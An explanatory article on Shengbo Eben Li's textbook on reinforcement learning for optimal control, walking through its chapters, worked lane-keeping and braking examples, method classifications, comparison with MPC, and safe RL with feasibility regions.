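# Shengbo Eben Li's textbook Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control

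## What the book is, whom it is for and how it is organised

*Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision and Optimal Control* is a textbook by Shengbo Eben Li that teaches reinforcement learning as a way to solve optimal control problems. Springer published the hardback in April 2023 and the paperback a year later. The book has eleven chapters, 462 pages and 217 illustrations. Li is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who works on automated driving, reinforcement learning and optimal control. He received his doctorate from Tsinghua in 2009 and later worked at Stanford, Michigan and Berkeley.

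Reinforcement learning (RL) means finding a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error or by computation, guided by a reward or cost signal. An optimal control problem is to choose actions over time for a dynamic system to minimise total cost or maximise total reward within given constraints. The two overlap heavily. Bertsekas, in *Exact Dynamic Programming* (2019), treats reinforcement learning, approximate dynamic programming and neuro-dynamic programming as essentially equivalent names for one family of methods. But computer scientists and control engineers write the same problem in different symbols, and people trained in one field often need effort to read the other field's papers.

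Li says the book is meant to give researchers and practitioners a comprehensive view of RL and its connection with optimal control. A Chinese-language launch notice, *新书推荐* ("New book recommendation"), describes the intended readers as researchers and technical staff in engineering, especially industrial control, and adds that beginners are welcome. In a note to readers in the notice, Li says the book grew out of a graduate course at Tsinghua. Li also concedes that RL is mathematically deep, sprawling and hard to apply in engineering.

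Li's laboratory, iDLab, gives a reason for using RL in industrial control in its *Introduction* (2025), the guide to a software package for optimal control. Model predictive control (MPC) solves a short-horizon optimisation at every time step and applies only the first action, which is a heavy load for a vehicle's onboard computer. A policy trained beforehand needs only a quick evaluation at each step, because the hard computing is done during training.

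The code that accompanies Li's book contains a cleaning robot and several cars but no games, although the back cover opens with AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's programs for Go and the video game StarCraft. So Li was not writing mainly for readers who come for AlphaZero.

### The basic concepts, on one example

For example, a car may have to follow its lane at a steady 20 metres per second. The state is the information the controller needs at a given moment, which here is the car's distance e from the centre of the lane and its heading error ψ, the angle between the car's direction and the road's. The action is the steering angle δ. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Steering back towards the centre in proportion to e is one policy, and a neural network that takes e and ψ as inputs and outputs δ is another.

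In a tenth of a second the car covers two metres, so for small angles the state moves roughly like this, with L for the wheelbase and a prime for the next step:

e′ = e + 2ψ

ψ′ = ψ + (2/L)δ

A car half a metre off centre, pointing outward by 0.02 radians, will be 0.54 metres off at the next step.

A rule of motion and a reward together define a Markov decision process (MDP). Ribeiro and Rozada (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as s′ = f(s, a) and the reward as r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include enough information to predict what happens next. If it held only the car's offset from the lane centre, two cars half a metre from the centre would look identical, even if one was drifting back and the other was about to leave the lane. Where wind or ice makes the motion uncertain, probabilities P(s′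 | s, a) replace f.

The designer also has to define good driving. A control engineer would assign a cost to every step, for example e² + ρδ², where ρ sets how heavily sharp steering is penalised. An RL researcher would negate this cost and call it a reward. Both usually add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

| | RL notation | Control notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
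| State: offset and heading error | s | x |
| Action: steering angle | a | u |
| Signal at each step | reward r = −(e² + ρδ²) | cost l = e² + ρδ² |
| Aim | maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] | minimise E[l₀ + γl₁ + γ²l₂ + …] |
| Bellman equation | V∗(s) = max over a of E[r(s, a) + γV∗(s′)] | J∗(x) = min over u of E[l(x, u) + γJ∗(x′)] |

V and J in the last row are value functions, which give the expected total future reward or cost from a state under a given policy. For any fixed policy π, a value function satisfies the recursion V^π(s) = E[r(s, a) + γV^π(s′)], which means that a state's value is the expected reward from the current step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Li calls this the self-consistency condition in the second chapter, *Principles of RL Problems*. The Bellman equation differs only in using the best available action instead of the one π chooses, and Li describes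 it as the necessary and sufficient condition for an optimal policy.

Small numbers make the difference plain. Suppose the car is either centred or off centre. Being off centre costs 1 per step. Steering back costs an extra 0.5 and leaves the car centred from the next step on, where it stays at no cost. Let γ be 0.9. Under the policy "never steer", self-consistency requires J(off) = 1 + 0.9 J(off), so J(off) = 10. The Bellman equation compares the two actions:

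J∗(off) = min{1 + 0.9 J∗(off), 1.5 + 0.9 × 0} = 1.5

So the best policy is to steer. RL notation changes the values to −10 and −1.5 and replaces the min with a max, which gives the same policy.

The sign is only a convention, and the larger difference is in what each side assumes it knows. In *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a section of a general AI textbook, the agent initially knows the possible states and actions but not the dynamics or the reward function. Li defines RL more broadly. He counts an environment model as one of its four elements, along with state-action samples, a policy and reward signals, so an engineer who has equations for the car may use them and still be doing RL.

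### The chapters in order

Chapter 1 traces RL back to two sources, dynamic programming and trial-and-error learning, and gives noughts and crosses, Go and autonomous vehicles as applications. It then lists six challenges:

- the exploration-exploitation dilemma
- uncertainty and partial observability
- temporally delayed reward
- infeasibility from safety constraints
- non-stationary environments
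- lack of generalizability

All six apply to the car in the lane. To learn, the controller must try steering moves whose results it does not know, and some of those are dangerous on a real road. The car's cameras detect lane markings poorly in rain. A bad correction may cause harm only seconds later, which makes it hard to tell which action was at fault. Tyres wear, so the car comes to handle slightly differently from when the controller learned to drive it, and a policy that works on a motorway may fail on a mountain road. Of the six, a general RL course would be least likely to list infeasibility, where no available action can keep the car within its limits any longer, but Li later gives it most of a chapter.

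Chapter 2 introduces the basic concepts, including the four elements and the Bellman equation. It also distinguishes indirect methods, which solve Bellman's condition, from direct methods, which search over policies for the best overall result. The next five chapters take their titles from this distinction. Control engineers will probably turn first to the chapter's comparison of RL with MPC. Li also sets out five measures of learning performance: policy performance, learning accuracy, learning speed, sample efficiency and approximation accuracy. Separating them is useful in practice, since a method can learn from few samples and still take a long time to run.

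Chapters 3 and 4 teach methods that learn from experience, without a model. Monte Carlo methods (Chapter 3) run the system to the end of an episode, add up the rewards, and average over many episodes. Temporal-difference methods (Chapter 4) correct an estimate after every step, using the estimate for the next state. Suppose the car's controller estimates the cost of being off centre at 10, steers back at a cost of 1.5, and ends up centred, where the estimated cost is 0. It then moves its estimate from 10 part of the way towards 1.5, to 9.15 if the step size is 0.1. Li introduces SARSA and Q-learning, two standard temporal-difference algorithms, and compares both with Monte Carlo. Both chapters use the same example, a cleaning robot in a grid world, so a student can see the effect of changing the algorithm while the task stays the same.

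Li doesn't introduce dynamic programming, which computes values from a known model, until Chapter 5. Many courses teach it first, followed by Monte Carlo and then temporal differences, as Hahsler does in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*. Li starts without a model and with finitely many states and actions, "for conciseness and ease of understanding". The drawback is that control engineers meet dynamic programming, the method familiar to them, third.

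The chapter's two main algorithms are policy iteration and value iteration. Policy iteration calculates the value of the current policy, switches to the actions that look best given those values, and repeats. For the two-state car, "never steer" has a value of 10 off centre. With that value, steering costs 1.5 and going straight costs 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so one round finds the best policy. Value iteration starts with a guess and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. If the guess is 0, the off-centre value goes to 1, then to 1.5, and stays there. Li explains policy iteration as a form of the Newton-Raphson method and value iteration as a fixed-point iteration, both numerical methods that most engineers have already used. He also covers linear quadratic control, the classical case in which the motion is linear and the cost is quadratic. The lane-following car is an example, since its angles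 are small and its errors are squared.

The earlier chapters use a table of values, which soon becomes too large as state variables are added. With a hundred levels each for offset and heading error, the car has 10,000 states, and with three more variables at the same resolution it has ten billion. In Chapter 6, Li replaces the table with a function that has adjustable parameters. The code for this chapter is an actor-critic algorithm, in which one function (the actor) represents the policy and another (the critic) estimates its value.

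Chapter 7 covers policy gradients, which adjust the policy's own parameters in the direction that improves the total result. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Harvard lecture notes, explains that when actions are continuous, even with a near-perfect table of action values, the controller must solve a maximisation each time it acts, which often takes a lot of computation. A policy with its own parameters returns an action, such as a steering angle, directly. The code adds a baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from the returns to make the gradient estimates less noisy.

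Li then returns to model-based methods in Chapter 8, which applies approximate dynamic programming (ADP) to problems with an infinite horizon. ADP replaces the exact tables of values and actions in dynamic programming with functions such as neural networks. Readers trained in control might expect this chapter straight after Chapter 5. Bertsekas, for example, covers exact dynamic programming as background and then moves to approximate methods. Li most likely puts ADP later because his version trains a policy function and a value function together, so students first need to learn function approximation and how to improve a policy with gradient steps. *Vehicle Tracking Control*, a code demonstration for the same chapter of the 2020 Tsinghua lecture notes, fits this explanation. Its training script uses a model of the vehicle and alternates policy evaluation with policy improvement on neural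 networks. A simulation then compares the trained policy with MPC. Vehicle tracking is still the Chapter 8 example in the published code.

Chapter 9 is titled "Finite Horizon ADP and State Constraints" in the library catalogue's record of Li's book and "State Constraints and Safety Consideration" on Springer's chapter page. The abstract fits the second title better because it is all about constraints and never mentions the finite horizon. A state constraint is a condition that the state must meet at every time step, written h(x) ≤ 0. For the car, it might be |e| − 1 ≤ 0, meaning the car is never more than a metre from the centre. The example in the code is emergency braking.

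In a finite-horizon problem, the task ends at a fixed time, so the value of a state depends on how much time is left. The continuous-time Bellman equation then contains an extra unknown, the rate at which the value changes with time, as Lin, Duan and colleagues point out in *Policy-Iteration-Based Finite-Horizon Approximate Dynamic Programming for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Optimal Control*, a paper from Li's group. This added difficulty helps to explain why Li covers infinite horizons first.

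Deep RL, where many newcomers expect to begin, does not come until Chapter 10. Chapter 11 covers advanced topics, which the publisher's description lists as robust RL, partially observable MDPs, multi-agent RL, inverse RL (inferring a reward from observed behaviour) and offline RL (learning from a fixed set of recorded data). These topics are not a good reason to buy the book, as Ronald Ortner's review in *Mathematical Reviews* (May 2024) describes the chapter as a brief discussion of miscellaneous topics. The published code goes only as far as Chapter 9.

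### Where to start

A reader from control should start with Chapter 2, for the vocabulary and the comparison with MPC, and then go straight to Chapter 5. The linear quadratic control there will be familiar, and RL's notion of policy iteration is easier to learn on a problem whose answer one can already derive. Chapters 3 and 4 then show what to do without a model. Chapters 6 and 7 are worth reading in full before Chapter 8, even for a reader interested only in model-based design, because the actor-critic structure comes from them.

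Someone from machine learning can skim Chapters 3, 4, 6 and 7 for notation, and probably Chapter 10 as well. The parts of Chapter 5 on average cost and linear quadratic control deserve more time, because engineers often judge a controller that runs indefinitely by its average cost per step, which a course built on discounted reward may not have covered. Chapters 8 and 9 depart furthest from a standard RL syllabus and are the main reason for this reader to read the book. Chapter 2 is still necessary for the terms "direct" and "indirect", which are not common in machine learning and appear in five of Li's chapter titles.

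## Choosing between model-based and model-free, direct and indirect methods

Li classifies RL algorithms by where they get information about the system and how they search for the best policy. Li writes the goal of every algorithm as optimising a weighted average of the value function over states. Model-based methods do this using the equations or probabilities of the dynamics, while model-free methods use only data sampled from the environment.

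*Direct and indirect reinforcement learning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2019) explains that the split between direct and indirect methods comes from optimal control. Direct optimal control describes the whole sequence of controls with a finite set of parameters and optimises those parameters numerically. Indirect optimal control first derives conditions that any optimal solution must meet, then solves them. In RL, the optimality condition is the Bellman equation.

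Other writers use "indirect" differently from Li. Hester and Stone, for example, use it for model-based methods, whereas Li's definition includes Q-learning, which has no model.

| | Model-free | Model-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | Monte Carlo, SARSA, Q-learning, DQN, SAC, DSAC | policy iteration, value iteration, ADP |
| Direct | basic policy gradient, A3C, TRPO, PPO, DDPG, TD3 | PILCO, Dreamer |

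Li classifies the tabular methods and the basic policy gradient in his chapter titles, and Guan and colleagues classify ADP and the deep algorithms. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. A3C runs several learners in parallel. TRPO and PPO limit how far the policy can move in one update, while DDPG and TD3 learn a policy that outputs a single action instead of probabilities. SAC and DSAC reward some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. PILCO and Dreamer learn a model and compute the policy gradient through it. Deep networks can be used in either approach, which is probably why the title of Li's Chapter 10, "Deep Reinforcement Learning", contains neither label.

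The distinction between direct and indirect methods is not sharp. Guan and colleagues classify an algorithm with an explicit policy by how its inventors derived it. DDPG counts as direct because it is derived from a theorem about policy gradients, although its critic learns from one-step targets much as Q-learning does. Soft Q-learning, a relative of SAC, appears as indirect in one of their tables and as direct in another. So the labels are a good guide to how an algorithm was derived, but a reader who has only the code may not be able to tell which label applies.

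### Policy iteration and value iteration, worked through

The following example is not from Li's book. A system with a single state moves by x′ = x + u and costs x² + u² per step, with no discount. The motion is linear and the cost quadratic, so the value function has the form J(x) = p·x², and only the number p is unknown. The Bellman equation is

p·x² = min over u of [x² + u² + p(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best action, u = −kx with k = p/(1 + p). Putting that back into the equation leaves

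p = 1 + p/(1 + p)

The positive solution is p = 1.61803, and the best policy is u = −0.618x.

Value iteration uses the right-hand side as an update rule. Starting from p = 0, it gives 1, then 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6154. Li calls this a fixed-point iteration because it applies the same function to its own output until the output stops changing. Near the solution, each pass divides the error by about seven.

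Policy iteration starts from a policy instead, for example u = −x, which takes the state to zero in one step.

1. Evaluate the policy. Moving from x to zero costs x² + x², and nothing after that, so p = 2.
2. Improve it. With p = 2, the best k is 2/3, so the new policy is u = −(2/3)x.
3. Evaluate again. For any policy u = −kx, self-consistency requires p = 1 + k² + p(1 − k)². With k = 2/3 this gives p = 1.625.
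4. Improve and evaluate once more. Now k = 0.619 and p = 1.61804.

The error falls from 0.38 to 0.007 and then to 0.000003. Such a fast drop is typical of the Newton-Raphson method, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting linear equation. The curve here is 1 + p/(1 + p), and its tangent at p = 2 is 13/9 + p/9. The self-consistency equation for u = −(2/3)x has the same right-hand side as this tangent, so Newton's method and policy iteration both arrive at 1.625. *Policy Iteration as one step of Newton's method* gives the general argument that picking the best policy for the current values linearises the Bellman equation around them, and evaluating that policy solves the linear equation.

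Policy iteration needs fewer passes than value iteration, but each takes more computation, because evaluating a policy exactly on a system with n states means solving n linear equations. Without a discount, it also needs a reasonable starting policy. The policy u = 0 leaves x where it is forever, so its total cost is infinite and gives no basis for improvement. Value iteration can start with all values set to zero. Li has a section on unifying the two methods, and the usual link between them is the number of evaluation sweeps between improvements. One sweep gives value iteration, and sweeping until the values settle gives policy iteration.

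A model-free method would have to find u = −0.618x without the model x′ = x + u. It could learn the action value Q(x, u), the total cost of taking action u now and following the policy afterwards. In this example Q has the form ax² + bxu + cu². Given this form and noise-free measurements, three recorded steps are enough to evaluate a policy, provided the ratio of action to state is different in each. For u = −x, Q is 3x² + 4xu + 3u². Minimising over u gives u = −(2/3)x, the same improvement as before, and the method can reuse the same three steps in the next round.

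But in some of those steps, the learner has to take actions other than the policy's u = −x. If the action is always −x, all three terms are multiples of x², and no amount of data will separate a, b and c. The learner also needs many more samples if the measurements are noisy, or if it isn't given the quadratic form of Q and has to fill in a table or train a network.

### When direct and indirect methods give the same algorithm

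Direct and indirect methods can both lead to an actor-critic algorithm. In the indirect version, policy evaluation trains the critic and policy improvement trains the actor. The direct version starts with only an actor, whose gradient contains the true value function. That function is unknown, so the algorithm trains a critic to estimate it.

Guan and colleagues compare the direct and indirect actor updates, which both raise the probability of actions that lead to high reward plus discounted future value. The direct gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, discounting later visits, and uses the true value function. The indirect gradient weights states by the distribution of starting states and uses the critic's estimate of the value function.

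The two updates become the same under these conditions:

- The system has finitely many states and actions, and under any policy the frequency with which it visits each state settles to a unique long-run distribution.
- For the indirect gradient, the starting states follow that long-run distribution.
- For the direct gradient, the starting states follow it too, or the discount factor approaches 1.
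- The direct method uses the critic's estimate in place of the true values.

These conditions are demanding. The long-run distribution depends on the policy, so it shifts with every update, and a car that starts each training run in the middle of the lane does not meet the second condition. The last condition removes one of the two differences by substitution. The result explains why the code for direct and indirect actor-critics can look almost identical, but it doesn't guarantee that they learn the same policy.

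An experiment in the same paper shows what happens when the conditions fail, using a grid world with 16 states, a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. When the researchers left one state out of the starting distribution, gradients weighted by starting states never improved the policy there, which lowered the value of the states connected to it. Gradients weighted by visits did not have this problem. Methods that used the critic's estimate learned more slowly than those that used simulated returns when the critic was updated only five times between policy updates, but most of that gap disappeared with thirty updates. The researchers recommend updating the critic more often than the policy, and their results also suggest that training runs should start from as wide a range of states as possible.

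Direct and indirect methods also have different guarantees. Under standard conditions on step sizes and noise, a direct method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which may be only a local optimum. For an indirect method, Guan and colleagues cite a bound of (δ + 2γε)/(1 − γ)² on the final error, where ε is the critic's worst error and δ is the worst error in the improvement step. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the bound is 18, which would be too loose to be useful in their grid world, where no state is worth more than 1.

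### What a model buys and what its errors cost

Using a model usually reduces the number of samples needed. For example, the lane-following car in the first section is described by its offset, heading error and steering angle. If an engineer knows that the motion is linear but doesn't know the coefficients, three noise-free steps are enough to fit them, because each step gives one equation for the next offset and one for the next heading error. A model-free method with a quadratic Q-function has six coefficients to fit, and each step gives only one equation. The gap widens as state variables are added.

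A model can also supply gradients. In the scalar example, the effect of the action on future cost is 2p·x′ multiplied by the rate at which x′ changes with u, which the model gives as 1. A model-free policy gradient has to infer the direction by comparing the costs of randomly varied actions, which takes more samples. Guan and colleagues distinguish this use of a model, which requires differentiable equations, from using the model only to generate extra data for a model-free algorithm. An engineer who can't access a simulator's equations can still use it to generate data.

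Model error may barely affect performance or may make the system unstable. Suppose the engineer designs u = −0.618x for x′ = x + u, but the real actuator has half the assumed effect. The total cost is then 2.64x², about 3 per cent more than the 2.56x² of the best policy on the real system. If the actuator is four times as strong as assumed, each correction overshoots and multiplies the state by −1.47, so the error grows without limit. Policy iteration converges even when the model is wrong, so only data from the real system can reveal either mistake. *Week 5*, the notes for a deep RL course based partly on Mohammad Hossein Rohban's lectures, describes the same trade-off between higher sample efficiency and the difficulty of getting an accurate model.

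Learning from samples is better than relying on a model when no one can write down good equations, as with tyres on broken ice or the reactions of other drivers, and when trials are cheap and harmless. In many engineering problems, neither condition holds completely. A sensible approach is then to train on the model first, test the policy on the real system, and use the recorded data to correct the model or fine-tune the policy. State constraints don't determine the choice, since Li notes that the constrained algorithms in Chapter 9 have both model-free and model-based forms.

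In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Decision-Making and Control*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) review RL for intelligent vehicles and conclude that both learning efficiency and generalisation to different conditions need to improve. A model helps with learning efficiency, but it helps with generalisation only if it is also accurate in the new conditions.

### RL compared with MPC

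An engineer with a good model could also use MPC, but it requires more computation on board. If MPC plans the lane-following car's steering two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second, it has to optimise twenty steering angles before the next step. A policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units may take hours to train, but it then needs only about 4,300 multiplications to compute each steering angle.

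MPC adapts more easily than a trained policy. If the car takes on a heavy load, the engineer changes the mass in the model and the next solution accounts for it. A trained policy needs retraining unless the load was one of its inputs and varied during training. MPC also solves the problem only from the car's current state, whereas a trained policy has to perform well in every state the car might reach.

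The two can be combined. In *Newton's method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, Bertsekas treats offline training and online play as separate algorithms that work together, following the example of AlphaZero. His *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* points out that the player produced by AlphaZero's training is too inaccurate to use directly. During a game, the program searches several moves ahead and uses the trained network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Bertsekas shows that this online search amounts to a Newton step on the Bellman equation, starting from the result of training.

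In the scalar example, suppose training stopped early with the estimate p = 1, which is 38 per cent too low. A controller that looks one step ahead and uses this estimate for the cost of all later steps chooses u = −x/2. The true cost of that policy is 1.667x², only 3 per cent above the optimum. In MPC, an engineer can likewise add a trained value function as the cost of the last predicted state, which allows a shorter horizon and reduces online computation.

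Bertsekas expanded the treatment of MPC in the 2025 edition of his course textbook and lectured on its link with RL at Harvard that June. The same web page links to a statement by Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer, in favour of abandoning RL for MPC. The Newton argument is a good reason to keep both, but it holds only if the lookahead uses a correct model. If the model is wrong, the online step improves the policy for the modelled system rather than the real one.

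### Approximate dynamic programming over infinite and finite horizons

For the lane-following car over an infinite horizon, ADP trains the policy network and the value network by repeating three steps:

1. Draw a batch of offsets and heading errors, let the policy network choose steering angles, and compute the next states from the model.
2. Adjust the value network so that its output for each state comes closer to the cost of the step plus the discounted value of the next state.
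3. Keep the value network fixed and adjust the policy network to reduce that same sum, using gradients through the model.

In step 2 the value of the next state serves as a fixed target. One can instead adjust both sides of the Bellman equation at once to shrink the gap between them. According to *ADP notes*, this method is much more stable and has a richer theory, but it often performs worse in practice.

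In a finite-horizon problem, the best action also depends on the time left. If the final state carries no cost, the values of p from value iteration on the scalar example (1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6154) are optimal with one, two, three and four steps left. With one step left, the best action is to do nothing, because any correction would help only after the task has ended. With two steps left it is u = −0.5x, with three it is u = −0.6x, and as the number of steps increases the policy approaches u = −0.618x. A controller for a short task therefore needs time as an input, or a separate policy for each step.

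Lin and colleagues studied a continuous-time problem whose Bellman equation has an extra unknown, the rate at which the value changes with time. They linked this rate to the cost at the final moment, which allowed them to use policy iteration with an actor and a critic. They simulated the method on a linear quadratic problem and a nonlinear vehicle-tracking problem.

Lane keeping has no natural end, so it suits the infinite-horizon version, which is also simpler to train. Parking within ten seconds is a finite-horizon task.

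### Which method suits which of the book's examples

The cleaning robot moves on a grid, so it has few states and a table is enough. If the designer doesn't know how the robot's wheels slip or where it will get stuck, the choice is between Monte Carlo, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA and Q-learning don't have to wait for the end of a run, as Monte Carlo does, but they update towards different targets:

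SARSA: r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next

Q-learning: r + γ max over a of Q(s′, a)

SARSA's values therefore include the reward the robot loses through its own exploratory moves. Near a staircase, a robot trained with SARSA stays further from the edge while it still explores at random. Q-learning finds the shortest safe route, but the robot may fall more often while it is learning.

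Neural networks bring no benefit on a problem as small as a 16-state grid. Guan and colleagues solved one with exact policy iteration and with two methods that used a neural network for the values. By the eleventh iteration, both network methods had a mean squared error of about one ten-millionth, so they reached nearly the same values as the exact method but used far more computing.

The car on a grid road also has a finite number of states. If the designer knows the probability that a manoeuvre takes the car from one cell to another, dynamic programming gives the optimal policy without any trials. Value iteration is easier to program than policy iteration, but policy iteration is worth the extra effort when the discount factor is close to 1, because value iteration then needs many passes. If the probabilities are unknown, the methods for the cleaning robot apply here too.

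Vehicle tracking needs a different approach, because position, heading and speed vary continuously and a table would be far too large. The equations of motion are well known and differentiable, so infinite-horizon ADP is the natural first choice, with MPC as the benchmark, as in the Tsinghua course's demonstration. A team with only a closed simulator could use SAC or DSAC instead, but would need to simulate many more kilometres. MPC alone may be enough if the model changes often and the onboard computer can solve the MPC problem in time.

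## Keeping a learned controller within safety constraints

In Chapter 9, Li defines safety as a hard state constraint. The policy must keep h(x) ≤ 0 at every step, even if breaking the limit once would earn more reward.

Much RL research uses a looser definition. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), violations add to a separate cost, and the policy has to keep its expected total below a threshold. If a crash costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten is acceptable. This kind of limit suits fuel use or tyre wear better than collisions. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two definitions agree when the threshold is zero, because costs that are never negative can only add up to zero if each of them is zero.

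Li lists three ways to build state constraints into RL or ADP. The penalty function method adds a penalty for violations to the ordinary objective, so the designer has to guess how large the penalty should be. The Lagrange multiplier method adjusts the penalty during training, raising it while the policy still breaks the constraint. The feasible descent direction method changes the policy only in directions that improve the objective and respect the constraint. None of these methods can prevent a violation from a state where every policy leads to one.

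### A car that cannot stop in time

A braking car shows how infeasibility arises. (The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Li.) The car travels at 10 m/s, an obstacle stands 9 m ahead, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 10 m, so a crash is certain.

A controller that only checks whether the distance to the obstacle is above zero cannot detect in advance that a collision is unavoidable. Under full braking, the distance in metres after t seconds is 9 − 10t + 2.5t². The car is still 1.5 m away after one second and 0.2 m away after 1.3 seconds, so the check passes. In steps of 0.1 s, it first fails at step 14, when the car has already hit the obstacle.

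The test v²/(2a) − d ≤ 0 fails immediately, because 10 − 9 = 1. It uses only the present speed and distance but covers the whole future, because it assumes the hardest possible braking from now on. To be in the feasible region, this car needs at least 10 m of clear road at 10 m/s and at least 40 m at 20 m/s.

Li's group had worked on emergency braking, the example in the Chapter 9 code, before the book came out. *Feasibility Enhancement of Constrained Receding Horizon Control Using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a further difficulty. Its model computes the next distance from the present speed, d′ = d − 0.1v, so braking does not affect that distance, and constraining it places no limit on the next action. The paper therefore constrains a later step, which braking does affect.

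They tested this on a car that follows another at a set distance. The controller with one such constraint never broke the limit, and neither did one that checked the distance at each of the next 50 steps, but one that checked only 10 steps ahead did. The single constraint also cut computing time by 14 to 23 per cent.

### Actor, critic and scenery

Because no policy can keep the system within its constraints from some states, Li argues that an algorithm has to learn the best policy together with the region where that policy can work. His actor-critic-scenery (ACS) structure adds a third element to actor-critic, the scenery, which describes this feasible region. The algorithm updates the scenery in a step called region identification, alongside policy evaluation and policy improvement. Li's aim is recursive feasibility, meaning that if the controller can find a solution now, it will also find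 one at every later step.

Li also proposes two basic training modes for safe policy search. His abstract does not name them, but they are probably the two described in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026). In offline training and online implementation (OTOI), the controller learns in a simulator or from recorded data before anyone uses it. In simultaneous online training and implementation (SOTI), it learns on the real system. A braking policy that learns on the road must therefore avoid crashing throughout training, while crashes in a simulator are harmless.

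### Which states stay safe

The group's feasibility theory, set out in a January 2026 revision of the 2024 paper *The Feasibility of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explains what region identification has to find. It distinguishes two kinds of constraint. The real-time constraint, that the car must never hit the obstacle, comes from the task and applies forever. The virtual-time constraint is the one the algorithm uses to search for a policy. The engineer may choose any virtual-time constraint that is at least as strict as the real-time one at the current step. For the braking car, it could be "distance above zero for the next ten steps" or v²/(2a) − d ≤ 0.

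A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from there. It is endlessly feasible if the problem also stays solvable at every later step, whichever of the permitted policies the controller follows. With the ten-step check, the state of the car that cannot stop in time is initially feasible, because full braking leaves the car 1.5 m from the obstacle after ten steps, but it is not endlessly feasible, because the problem becomes unsolvable as the car gets closer.

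Yang and colleagues apply both terms to individual policies as well as to states. Earlier feasibility theory came from MPC and covered only policies that solve the optimisation problem. A half-trained RL policy usually doesn't solve it, and may crash when it starts from states that a better policy could handle.

They prove that the largest endlessly feasible region contains exactly the states from which some policy can satisfy the real constraint forever. They also prove that if a virtual-time constraint is already weaker than the real one, weakening it further cannot enlarge the endlessly feasible region and may shrink it. A weaker constraint accepts more states at first, but it lets the car keep its speed for longer and brake too late.

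The ideal virtual-time constraint makes the two regions equal, so checking it at the current state is enough to tell whether the system can stay safe from then on. Engineers can build such a constraint from a feasibility function, which is zero or negative on a feasible region and positive outside it.

A control barrier function B limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the region:

B(x′) ≤ (1 − α)B(x)

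For the braking car, B can be v²/(2a) − d. If the car has 2 m to spare, B is −2, and with α = 0.1, B may rise to at most −1.8 at the next step. The car can use at most a tenth of its remaining spare distance per step, so it never runs out. A suitable B is hard to find, especially for systems with many state variables.

A Hamilton-Jacobi reachability function records the worst value of h along the whole future path. It satisfies a recursion much like the one for a value function, with a maximum in place of a sum:

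F(x) = max{h(x), F(x′)}

For a car under full braking, F is again v²/(2a) − d. Where no formula exists, an algorithm can learn F from samples the same way it learns values, with a discount factor added so that the repeated updates converge.

The experiment in the feasibility paper uses a car that can brake at up to 10 m/s², with a penalty for hard braking. The researchers controlled it with MPC and with an RL policy trained by ADP, each under four types of constraint: a distance check over several steps, a control barrier function, a safety index (closely related to the barrier function) and a reachability function.

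When MPC checked the distance only a few steps ahead, the car crashed from some states in which full braking would have saved it. With a ten-step check, the safe region was almost as large as possible. The barrier function was kv² − d, and k = 0.05 gave the largest region because it matches the car's real braking ability. Setting k to 0.5 assumes braking of only 1 m/s², so at 10 m/s the constraint requires 50 m of clear road instead of 5 m. Even with k = 0.05, the barrier function made the car brake earlier than the reachability function did, because it also limits the rate of approach.

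The RL policies' feasible regions were small after 10 training iterations and nearly as large as possible after 10,000. In a second task, a unicycle had to avoid a round obstacle. The researchers had no formula for the reachability function, so they trained a network to approximate it. The resulting region was much larger than the one from their hand-designed barrier function. Learning the region is therefore most useful when an engineer can't derive it, although its accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

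### Feasible policy iteration

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) turns the ACS idea into a specific algorithm. Each round evaluates the policy, identifies its feasible region, and then improves the policy. Outside the region, the new policy reduces the feasibility function, which moves the system towards safety. Inside the region, it increases the reward, but only with actions that keep the system there.

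This rule prevents the feasible region from shrinking. The researchers prove that the region grows to the largest possible one and that rewards inside it never fall from one round to the next. The Lagrange method has no such guarantee during training, and in practice its violations and rewards often fluctuate.

They tested the algorithm on twelve tasks. In four grid worlds, it quickly reached zero violations and the best return, while Q-learning with a Lagrange multiplier was slower and oscillated. On the other eight, they combined it with SAC and compared it with four baselines. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian add multipliers to standard algorithms, SAC-CBF adds a hand-designed barrier function, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) approximates the constraint with a linear function at each update. The table gives the percentage of test runs with a violation on the four classic control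 tasks.

| | Car following | Lane keeping | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible policy iteration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO | 4.2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 100 |
| SAC-CBF | 4.2 | 0 | 8.7 | 31.1 |
| MPC without constraints | 20.8 | 43.5 | 17.4 | 100 |

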